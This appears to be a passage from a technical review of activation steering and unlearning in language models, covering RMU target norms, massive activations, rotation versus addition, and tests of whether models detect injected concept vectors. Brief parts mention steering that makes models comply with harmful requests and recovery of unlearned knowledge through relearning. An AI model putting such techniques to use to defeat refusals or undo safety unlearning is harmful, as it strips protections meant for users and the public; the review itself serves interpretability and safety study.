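| 31 | 66.0 / 43.4 / 58.2 | 70.4 / 43.4 / 62.1 | 64.8 / 40.6 / 60.1 |

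Unlearning still mostly failed in the last layers, even though the target was five times the norm. One possible reason is that the optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step however large the loss is, so 500 training steps may have been too few to reach a very long target. The results were also erratic. In Yi 6B, biology accuracy was 26.1 percent at layer 7, 63.3 at layer 8 and 26.2 at layer 9, and the residual norm probably doesn't change enough between neighbouring layers to explain this.

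The retain text can matter more than the target length. Huu-Tien and colleagues normally used Wikipedia articles as retain text. When they used WMDP's instead, which resembles the forget text, Adaptive RMU on Zephyr substantially reduced biology accuracy at only three layers, and MMLU fell below 39 percent at all three.

Researchers still use both versions. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses both as baselines, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the layer and the coefficient of ordinary RMU separately.

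### An update spent on the first token

A target length can suit most tokens in a layer and still be badly wrong for one of them. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught GPT-2 Small the birth cities of invented people, then used RMU to try to make it forget the cities of 48 of those people. A run counted as successful if accuracy on the 48 fell to 0.15 or less, accuracy on the other people stayed at 80 percent or more of its earlier value, and perplexity rose by at most 20 percent.

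In the first attempt, almost all of the update moved the residual vector at the first position, whose norm was about 3,000, compared with about 87 at other positions. The model unlearned nothing, and its perplexity rose.

The form of the loss explains why. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) writes the RMU loss as a sum over tokens, with a gradient at each token proportional to h − cu. For a ten-token prompt with c = 305 (3.5 times the ordinary norm) and vectors perpendicular to u, the first token's squared distance from the target is about 9.1 million, and those of the other nine add up to 0.9 million. The first token accounts for 91 percent of the loss, though it has little to do with which city the model names.

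Kaleem changed the positions at which the loss applied, and later the layer and the model.

| Positions steered | Model and layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | GPT-2 Small, 6 of 12 | Forget accuracy stayed at 1.0 and perplexity rose |
| All except the first and padding | GPT-2 Small | Forget accuracy stopped at 0.99 |
| Last prompt token and answer | GPT-2 Small, 9 of 12 | Forget accuracy never fell below 0.99 within the perplexity limit |
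| Last prompt token and answer | Qwen3-0.6B, 21 of 28 | Forget accuracy reached 0.149, with perplexity up 19.5 percent |

Leaving out the first token fixed the misdirected update but did not make GPT-2 forget. The forget and retain prompts had the same wording apart from the names, so the two terms of the loss pulled the same words in opposite directions. Steering only the last prompt token and the answer avoided most of that conflict, but GPT-2 still didn't forget. The first token's norm therefore caused a problem in the first run but doesn't explain the overall failure on GPT-2. A short target doesn't explain it either, since Kaleem set c to 3.5 times the mean token norm.

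Even on Qwen3, the unlearning succeeded only partly. A probe could no longer find the city in the residual stream, but after fine-tuning on half of the forgotten facts, the model recovered the other half much better than a model that had never learned the facts.

### How massive activations arise

The first token's norm is large because a few of its entries are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry of the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median entry. In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median about 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 entries were massive activations, all in two dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, massive activations occurred only at the first token. In Mistral 7B and several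 other models, they also occurred at other punctuation and at words such as "of".

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how they arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention sublayer applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In the early layers, these maps turn the vector towards a particular direction s. One early MLP then strongly amplifies that direction. For each affected dimension k, its output is roughly

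F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)²,

where x is the normalized input and λₖ is very large. Tokens that don't point along s produce ordinary outputs. The large entries stay in the stream through the middle layers, until one or more late sublayers write nearly equal values with the opposite sign. Cancelling is feasible here because the entries are almost the same in every prompt.

Whether a token produces massive activations depends much more on its position than on its meaning. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced them when placed first, but those tokens rarely did so later in the text.

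Chance partly determines which dimensions become massive. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed, and no two models shared any of their three largest dimensions. The size of the activations depends on training settings. In small models they trained, the peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay halved it.

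### One large entry shrinks the others

Normalization divides every entry by the same number, so a massive activation makes all the other entries smaller. For example, a vector with 4,096 entries of size 0.2 has a root-mean-square of 0.2, and RMSNorm scales each entry to size 1. If two entries are replaced with 2,622 and 1,547, the largest two activations in Llama 2 7B, the root-mean-square rises to about 48. After RMSNorm, the ordinary entries shrink to 0.004, and the two large ones become 55 and 33. The next sublayer's input therefore consists almost entirely of these two numbers. Their ratio hardly varies, so the input is nearly the same at every token with these massive activations.

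The large entries need not produce a large output. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that the learned gains are small for dimensions with persistent outliers. The outliers raise the norm by which every entry is divided, and the small gains then shrink the outliers themselves, which reduces the sublayer's output.

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, tested this damping directly in a video generation model. They changed the massive dimension at selected tokens and measured what the next attention and MLP sublayers added there. Setting it to 2.5 times its largest value roughly halved these additions, and setting it to zero raised them to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their normal size. Language models also divide by a shared scale, though the size of the effect may differ.

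This damping affects ablation results. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values left it at 4.88, and setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on these entries, but not on any prompt-specific information in them. An experimenter who only zeroed them would overestimate how much information they carry, because zeroing them also greatly enlarges every other entry after normalization.

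### Attention sinks without large norms

Many attention heads give the first token a large share of their attention even when it is irrelevant. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero even when no token is useful to the head. A token whose normalized vector is nearly constant works well as a sink because the head can learn to match it in every prompt. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sinks in Llama 2 7B then add almost the same vector at every position, much like a bias term.

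Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. This pattern is consistent with large norms being necessary for sinks, but it doesn't show that they are.

Training experiments show that they are not. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7B Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each and measured the largest activation and the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are.

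| Variant | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of sublayer outputs | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Entry-by-entry squashing function instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Learned gate on each attention head's output | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |

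The second and third variants kept their sinks but had much smaller activations, while the fourth had huge activations but few sinks. When a gate that depended on the current token let a head reduce its own output, both the sinks and the huge activations nearly disappeared.

The GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm's division support the same conclusion. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm normally jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, while in the LayerNorm-free version it stayed between about 300 and 500 across all layers. But the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent.

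A model that divides by a constant probably loses the large norm because a vector of length 3,600 would enter each sublayer many times larger than the others. Baroni and colleagues also added a training penalty on uneven norms, but the large norm disappeared even without it. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning and ordinary LayerNorm kept the large norm, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. However, Baroni and colleagues give the attention figures only for the original and LayerNorm-free models, so some of the ten-point fall could come from fine-tuning.

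If sinks don't require a large norm, the norm may mainly regulate training and have little effect on the forward computation. Gradients from many later positions accumulate at the sink, and the derivative of RMSNorm shrinks them in inverse proportion to the norm. McClendon and colleagues removed large entries one at a time in a model with 51 million parameters and found that the gradient multiplied by the root-mean-square stayed almost constant, at 0.89 to 0.95.

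### Averages and interventions that include the first token

The first token could explain why the average norm over prompt tokens is unusually high in Qwen3-1.7B, since nearly every token in the vocabulary produces massive activations at the first position of Qwen3 8B. In GPT-2, Kaleem's figures give an average norm of 378 over a ten-token prompt and 93 over 512 tokens. An experimenter who aimed for a relative strength of 0.5 using the ten-token average would get 2.2 at ordinary tokens.

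Scaling each addition to the token's own norm, as Xenos and colleagues do, corrects the strength at ordinary tokens but risks disrupting the first token. There it would add a vector of length 1,500, turning the first token's vector by 27 degrees. That vector is nearly constant, and many attention heads rely on it. A fixed vector of length 44 has the intended strength at ordinary tokens and turns the first token's vector by less than one degree. Experimenters who scale by token should therefore exclude the first token.

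Averaging the residual vectors themselves causes a larger error. If two ten-token prompts share a first-token vector, and their ordinary vectors are all perpendicular to it and to one another, the two averages have a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting one average from the other, as in many steering vectors, removes the shared part only if the prompts are equally long. The first token contributes 300 units to the average of a ten-token prompt and 250 to that of a twelve-token prompt. This difference of 50 comes only from the number of tokens, yet it is about twice the norm of the ordinary tokens' contribution to either average.

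Leaving out position 0 is enough for GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, the model Zephyr is based on, punctuation and common short words can also have massive activations. Huu-Tien and colleagues define h as an average over all tokens in a passage, so a target of five times the norm of h may not be five times the norm of an ordinary token. The affected positions differ between models, and the affected dimensions differ even between training seeds, so experimenters need to measure each token's norm in the model they are using before deciding what to leave out.

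## Whether steering works through direction or length

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of the residual vector. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original residual vector and is 41 percent longer. If the model then behaves differently or its output breaks down, either change could be responsible.

Several recent steering methods are based on the assumption that a concept such as refusal or truthfulness corresponds to a direction. They turn the residual vector towards that direction and keep the vector's length fixed. There is good evidence that concepts correspond to directions, but weaker evidence for keeping the length fixed.

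### Rotating instead of adding

In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) made an early case for preserving length. They observed that activations within a layer have roughly equal norms. Adding a vector large enough to change behaviour can upset those norms and produce gibberish, while a smaller one may do too little. Their method reflects unwanted activations across a learned boundary, then turns them by a learned angle. Both steps preserve length. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 29.6 to 51.8 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for an additive method. Preserving length can't explain most of this gain, because a version without the learned angles also preserved length and scored only 30.1 percent.

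*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) treats direction as the basic unit of representation because RMSNorm discards length before each sublayer. Its method rotates activations within a fixed plane that contains the concept's direction and the main axis along which that direction varies between layers. If length is held constant, addition and ablation become special cases of rotation. Addition can turn a vector by less than 180 degrees, and ablation leaves it at 90 degrees to the removed direction.

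This is a good argument that direction matters, but it is not a reason to preserve the length of the residual stream, because the next sublayer receives an input of standard length whether or not the experimenter restores the original norm. Vu and Nguyen, however, rotate the normalized copy that each sublayer receives. A change in length there would reach the sublayer, so preserving length makes more sense. Even so, their basic method often produced incoherent text in two 3B models over a wide range of angles. Rotating only the activations that already pointed partly towards the refusal direction made the output more stable.

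Spherical steering rotates the residual vector directly towards the concept. Write s for the concept's direction, with length 1, and p for the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to s. Rotating h until its cosine with s equals γ gives

h′ = ‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) p).

The vector in brackets has length 1, so h′ has the same length as h. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes a version that rotates an activation only when it points far enough toward the opposite of the concept.

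Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, also restore the original norm after steering. They justify this by noting that last-token norms vary little within a layer, with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 7.3 percent of the mean in four models. This shows which norms are normal, but it doesn't show that a moderately longer vector does harm.

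### Separating the angle from the length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested changes in direction and length separately. They compared six methods on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each model and dataset, they built one concept direction from 256 pairs of contrasting texts and steered every token at three-quarters of the model's depth.

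| Method | What it does | Preserves length | Same cosine at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | Adds αs with one α for all tokens | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | Does the same, then restores the original length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds αs with α calculated for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical rotation | Applies the formula above | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Turns every token towards s by one angle | Yes | No |
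| Rotation with a length factor | Multiplies the rotated vector by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Where a method did not give every token the same cosine, they adjusted its strength until the average cosine reached the target.

Matched addition and spherical rotation produce vectors with the same direction. If h starts with cosine c to the concept, the addition that reaches γ is

α = ‖h‖(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

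Adding a multiple of s to h leaves the part of h perpendicular to s unchanged, so h's length is multiplied by √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²), where c and γ are its cosines with s before and after the addition. If h starts perpendicular to s, reaching a cosine of 0.3 lengthens it by 5 percent, 0.5 by 15 percent, and 0.7 by 40 percent. At high cosines, matched addition usually had much lower perplexity than spherical rotation and kept more general knowledge, although both turned each token's vector by the same angle.

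The length factor β gives a cleaner test because it changes the length by a chosen amount while keeping the direction fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva tried factors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The table below gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the change in task score in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
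|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the vector by 20 percent reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. This increase gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs at that cosine and in 62 of 70 at a cosine of 0.5, though the described design implies 56 runs and the count of 70 is unexplained. No larger increase was tested, so the best length at high cosines may be greater still.

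These results support the view that concepts lie mainly in direction. At a fixed cosine, the task score varied by at most 2.5 points across the four length factors, and by about half a point at a cosine of 0.3. The probe experiments also support it, since removing the length of activations hardly affected how well a probe could read the concept. Preserving length was not always best, though, since a factor of 1.0 gave the lowest perplexity only at a cosine of 0.1, where it tied with a factor of 0.9.

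However, the 1.8-fold reduction has little practical value. A model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is already badly broken, and its task score was lower than at a cosine of 0.5. At a cosine of 0.3, steering achieved most of its benefit with a much smaller rise in perplexity, and length made almost no difference. Length mattered more in Llama 3.1 70B, where a factor of 1.2 reduced the perplexity ratio from 19.2 to 11.2 at a cosine of 0.5. The experiments covered only one layer per model, and the best length may differ at other layers.

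Another comparison in the same study complicates the case for extra length. At the same α, fixed addition and rescaled addition turn each token in the same direction, but only fixed addition lengthens the vector. Their perplexities were close at all strengths. Fixed-angle rotation preserves length, like rescaled addition, but had far higher perplexity at high average cosines. How the turning is distributed over tokens therefore seems to matter more than whether the method preserves length.

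The first token may be part of the reason. Its vector is very long, so adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, while rotating it by a fixed angle changes its direction as much as any other token's. Repeating the comparison without steering the first token would test this.

### Why extra length might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a vector's length limits how much information it can carry. If so, strong steering at a fixed length would leave too little capacity for the rest of the context, and a longer vector would restore it. They did not test this explanation.

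The normalization layers cast doubt on the simple form of the length explanation. All seven models normalize the input to each sublayer, so changing the length factor β doesn't change the vector that the next sublayer receives. At a cosine of 0.7, the concept accounts for 49 percent of the squared length for every β, so extra length doesn't increase the share left for other information.

Lengthening the residual stream reduces the influence of later layers, because their outputs are added to a larger vector. Lengthening it by a factor of 1.2 is equivalent to shrinking the outputs of the last quarter of the model's layers by 17 percent, which could help if those layers respond badly to a heavily steered input.

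The extra length also restores some of the original content that the rotation removed. Rotating a perpendicular vector to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks that content to 71 percent of its length, and a factor of 1.2 brings it back to 86 percent. Later layers write corrections of a typical size, which may then fit the stream better. This explanation is also a hypothesis. It predicts that too much extra length would do harm, because the last layers would eventually contribute almost nothing. At a cosine of 0.1, where steering did little damage, extra length did slightly raise perplexity.

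### Results that favour a fixed length

Other experiments have found an advantage in preserving length. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) steers models away from several kinds of harmful answer, and its spherical update defended against harmful prompts more often than a matched additive update. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls norm preservation essential. Its rotation made models comply with harmful requests far more often than the implementation of Angular Steering it was compared with, which the paper says distorts norms.

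These results are compatible with those of Aparin and Gaintseva if large or irregular changes in length are harmful and modest ones are not. They may also arise because the methods turn h by different angles. Suppose two methods use the same step, perpendicular to h and 1.05 times as long. Following the step around the sphere turns h by 60 degrees, but adding it in a straight line turns h by only 46 degrees. The additive method could then do worse because it turns h less.

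Gemma 2 9B is a useful test for any rule about length because its activation norms vary widely. At the layer Aparin and Gaintseva steered, the standard deviation of last-token norms was 53 percent of the mean in Gemma, compared with 6 to 9 percent in the other six models. The assumption that all activations in a layer lie on one sphere therefore describes Gemma poorly, though a method can still preserve each token's own length.

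### Very large coefficients

Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B just before the final normalization, where the prediction depends only on the proportions in which the original and added vectors are mixed. At that point, adding the steering vector s gives the same result as rotating towards it if both reach the same cosine similarity with s.

The effect of steering therefore levels off as the coefficient grows. With coefficients of 500, 1,500 and 3,000, the average cosine between the steered vector and the refusal direction was 0.43, 0.74 and 0.90. For a typical wrong answer, a coefficient of 3,000 leaves the steered vector about 27 degrees from that direction, and doubling the coefficient would bring it only 12 degrees closer. Steering turned 13 percent of wrong answers into full refusals at a coefficient of 500, and 30 percent at both 1,500 and 3,000.

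An addition at this site can change only the next token, and the model writes the rest of its answer without steering, so that ceiling has little to do with how the model represents refusal. When Kazei simply forced answers to begin with "As", a common opening for refusals, 37 percent became refusals.

Steering at an earlier layer gave a different pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei added a refusal direction at layer 19 with coefficients of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, or about 6, 12 and 25 times the average norm. As the coefficient increased, the share of wrong answers that became refusals fell from 87 to 67 and then 57 percent. Steering in the opposite direction with a coefficient of 2,000 made some answers begin with stray Ukrainian or French words. According to Kazei, the remaining layers had to process vectors far outside their normal range, so the simple limit no longer applied.

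A limit does exist at earlier layers too, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for pre-norm models. Each later sublayer receives a normalized input, so the length of its output is bounded however large the coefficient becomes. The added vector eventually outweighs all the later outputs, and the prediction approaches

unembedding of Norm(v),

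where v is the added vector. In their experiments, prediction error rose with the coefficient and then levelled off. By that stage the prediction no longer depended on the prompt. With a coefficient of 200 on a vector for joy, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

Both accounts can be right. At a large but finite coefficient, later layers receive an abnormal input and still affect the prediction, so the effect of steering can rise and fall before it settles. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probabilities of most words related to a concept rose and then fell, while those of a few kept rising. A steering strength is therefore not necessarily safe because its effect has levelled off. The direction may also be right even if the effect declines at high strength.

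### Comparing two steering methods fairly

Additive methods can share one setting for relative strength, but Xenos and colleagues note that rotation methods have "no directly comparable knob". Their experiments vary each method over its own range. The angle between the vectors before and after steering can serve as a common measure, since an experimenter can calculate it for any method. The formula for α gives the addition that matches a given rotation.

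The comparison should use the same concept direction, layer and tokens, and match the angle at each token. Matching only the average angle isn't enough, as the gap between rescaled addition and fixed-angle rotation shows. A method's angle setting may also differ from the angle by which the whole vector turns. Angular Steering, for example, rotates only the part of a vector that lies in its chosen plane. If that part is 20 percent as long as the whole vector, a 90-degree turn within the plane turns the whole vector by only 16 degrees.

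To test whether preserving an activation's length helps, an experimenter can rescale the output of one steering method to the length produced by another, without changing its direction. Comparing an additive method with a rotation that also selects which tokens or angles to use can't answer the question, because that selection could also affect the results.

Even with equal angles to the concept and equal lengths, two steered vectors can differ in everything else they contain. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose among these vectors by minimizing

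(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h),

where h and the steered vector x both have length 1, and Σ gives more weight to directions in which ordinary activations are large. If Σ weights all directions equally, the best choice is the ordinary spherical rotation. In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure of damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested vectors with the same length and cosine but a different perpendicular part. Turning that part by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by 22 or 23 percent on average, depending on the direction of the turn. The ordinary rotation was nearly always the best of the vectors they tried, but they tested only a few directions, so a vector chosen to minimize damage could do better.

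When experimenters can't match the angles, they can compare side effects at equal rates of steering success. In Gemma 2 9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that addition reduced benchmark performance by 10 to 20 percent when it succeeded 30 to 40 percent of the time. Angular Steering preserved performance but succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, so its side effects may have been smaller only because it steered less.

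## Whether models detect a concept or a large disturbance

Researchers can also use steering to test whether a model can report a change to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "dust" or "poetry" to the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Sometimes a model answered yes and named the concept. Lindsey takes this as evidence that the models have a limited and unreliable awareness of their internal states.

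A simpler explanation is that the model reacts to any large disturbance, since a vector long enough to affect the answer also turns the residual stream far from its usual direction. Another is that the vector makes "yes" more likely whatever the question is. These two explanations need different controls.

### The injected-thought experiment

To build a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the residual vector at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The test prompt told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey then multiplied the vector by 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injection and named the concept. The report also had to come before the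 concept's name, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. The model usually didn't report weaker injections, and stronger ones made it talk about the concept without reporting an injection, or produce garbled text. None of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection.

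Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Even then, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, less than half the success rate of concept vectors a quarter as long. The real gap is probably larger, because a concept trial counted as a success only if the model also named the concept correctly, a requirement that couldn't apply to random vectors.

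Lindsey also reversed the concept vectors, which keeps each vector's length and the line it lies along. At strength 4, the reversed vectors led to reports about as often as the originals, although they have no obvious meaning and the words the model named followed no pattern. The model therefore seems more sensitive to some directions than to others, but those directions don't have to stand for a concept it can name.

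### Random vectors of equal length

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a larger norm-matched control on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model only while it processed a first exchange with fixed text, then removed the vector and asked about the injection, so the model could use only what attention had stored for the earlier tokens. When the model had a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability that it answered "yes" rose from 0.8 percent without an injection to 39.9 percent with one. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

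The control replaced each concept vector with a random vector of the same length at every steered layer. Averaged over 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten repetitions, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points and concept vectors raised it by 21.1. The largest effect with any prompt was 10.9 points for random vectors and 45.1 for concept vectors. Length alone doesn't explain the result in this model.

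Zou, Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). They listed ten words, added a vector at one of them, and asked the model for that word's label or "none". The added vector was three to six times as long as the residual vector at that word. If the two are perpendicular, the addition rotates the residual vector by 72 to 81 degrees, so the next sublayer receives mostly the added vector.

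| Model | Strength | Concepts located | Random vectors located | Any position named, random vector | Any position named, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 48.3% | 0.84% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 71.6% | 6.71% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 84.2% | 0.00% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Random vectors did not make the models more likely to name a position, even though they nearly replaced the original content. The comparison favours concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 words that models located best and did not select random directions this way. But selection can't easily explain the result for Gemma. The researchers tested 600 random directions on 300 trials each, and a single direction that worked half the time would have raised the overall rate to 0.08 percent.

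After a random vector was injected, Qwen and Llama usually answered "none". When they did name a position, it was correct about a quarter of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance, so they apparently had some information about the location.

### A push towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added concept vectors to one sentence in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there, and subtracted the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES". The difference was −3.96 without an injection, and injecting a vector of length 5 at layer 0 raised it by 3.19. This counts as 97.3 percent detection relative to the uninjected baseline, although the model still favoured "NO" on average.

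They then made the same injections before questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The difference rose by 3.22. Across the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by −0.01 on average. The apparent detection was therefore entirely a general shift in how the model answered yes-or-no questions.

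A random vector of equal length can't rule out a general push towards "yes", because that push may depend on the vector's direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any particular direction, including one that later layers turn into a "yes". A concept vector with a cosine of 0.1 with that direction would push about six times as hard. It could then raise "yes" answers to every question while the random vector left the answers almost unchanged. An experimenter with only the random control would wrongly conclude that the model had detected the concept.

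Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Explanation | Random vector of equal length | Unrelated yes-or-no questions | Locating the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reacts to any large disturbance | Reported as often as a concept | No rise in "yes" | Succeeds with any vector |
| The vector pushes answers towards "yes" | Little effect | "Yes" rises equally | Fails |
| The model is sensitive to certain directions | Little effect | No rise in "yes" | Succeeds mainly with those directions |

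Lindsey had already tested Opus 4.1 on 20 unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the objection based on Llama 3.1 8B doesn't apply to Opus 4.1.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used control questions, some more informative than others. On questions with obvious answers, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this doesn't rule out a general push toward "yes". The rise from 0.8 to 39.9 percent multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. The same push on a question where "yes" starts at 0.001 percent would raise it to only 0.08 percent.

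Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. The same push would raise the probability of "yes" on these from 50 to about 99 percent, but the observed shift was at most 8 points, so a general push of that size is unlikely. But answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With some documents, they shifted more than answers to the question about injection, so part of the effect may be a general change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

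Asking the model to locate an injection avoids this problem, because a push towards "yes" doesn't favour one sentence over another. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B identified the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the model can use information about the injection. But these experiments used only concept vectors, so they don't show whether the model would locate other disturbances equally well.

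### Evidence that models detect noise

Models can detect disturbances that have no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They gave each model two sentences and altered its activations at every token of one of them, either by adding random noise to the output of every attention and MLP sublayer or by setting random entries of those outputs to zero. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. All eight models reached about 80 percent accuracy or better, and most reached 100 percent.

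They also checked whether localization was biased because models tend to pick the altered sentence whatever the question. They altered one of two sentences and asked a simple question, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a range of strengths at which the models could locate the disturbance, the models still answered more than 95 percent of these questions correctly. Within that range, most models also reported a disturbance more often as its strength increased, and other control questions ruled out a general tendency to answer "yes".

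Greater relative strength doesn't explain why these models detected noise and Zou and colleagues' models did not. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest noise in the usable range had a standard deviation of 0.010, or a length of about 0.64 per sublayer output. If the noise accumulates independently, its length after three layers is about 1.6. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured a median residual norm of 2.46 at that depth, so the relative strength was roughly 0.6. Zou and colleagues used a relative strength of 6 in the same model without getting more reports. But Zou and colleagues altered one word at one layer, while Fornasiere and colleagues added fresh noise throughout a sentence at every layer, which gives later tokens many more signs of a disturbance.

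The answer options matter too. Rubin and colleagues added a vector with four times the median residual norm to one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, and the model had to choose which one. With injections at layer 6, it located 42.8 percent of concept vectors and 32.6 percent of random ones, where chance was 11.1 percent. The model's advantage over chance was about two-thirds as large for random vectors as for concept vectors.

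This fits the traces in Zou and colleagues' data. Information about a random vector's location may influence the model's answer too weakly to displace "none". If so, requiring the model to name a position would reveal it. Zou and colleagues also found that one group of attention heads mainly controls whether the model names a position, while another mainly controls which position it names. Random vectors may affect the second group more than the first, though nobody has tested this.

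Vectors of equal length can also differ in how much they disrupt the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) therefore proposes random controls that match the concept vector's effect on later computation instead of its length. This is a stricter test, because a random vector of the same length may lie mostly in directions the model hardly uses and so have little effect. Ferrara matched the effect in only one of eight models, and in another the controls' effect was too large.

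The same experiments don't show whether concepts would still stand out against such a control, because none of the eight models distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength, simple probes distinguished the two kinds of run from the activations with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy. The activations in those two models therefore contained information about the change that the models failed to report.

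### Units of strength and differences between models

The studies set strength in different units, and for two of them the relative strength is unknown.

| Study | Unit of strength | Typical setting | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Multiple of the raw concept vector | 2 | Unknown |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Raw coefficient at about a third of the layers | 20, 10 and 2.5 in three models | Unknown |
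| Hahami and colleagues | Length of the added vector | 5 at layer 2 | About 2.0 |
| Zou and colleagues | Multiple of each token's norm | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Rubin and colleagues | Multiple of the median norm | 4 | About 4 |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Standard deviation of the noise | 0.003 to 0.010 in Llama 3.1 8B | About 0.2 to 0.6 after three layers |

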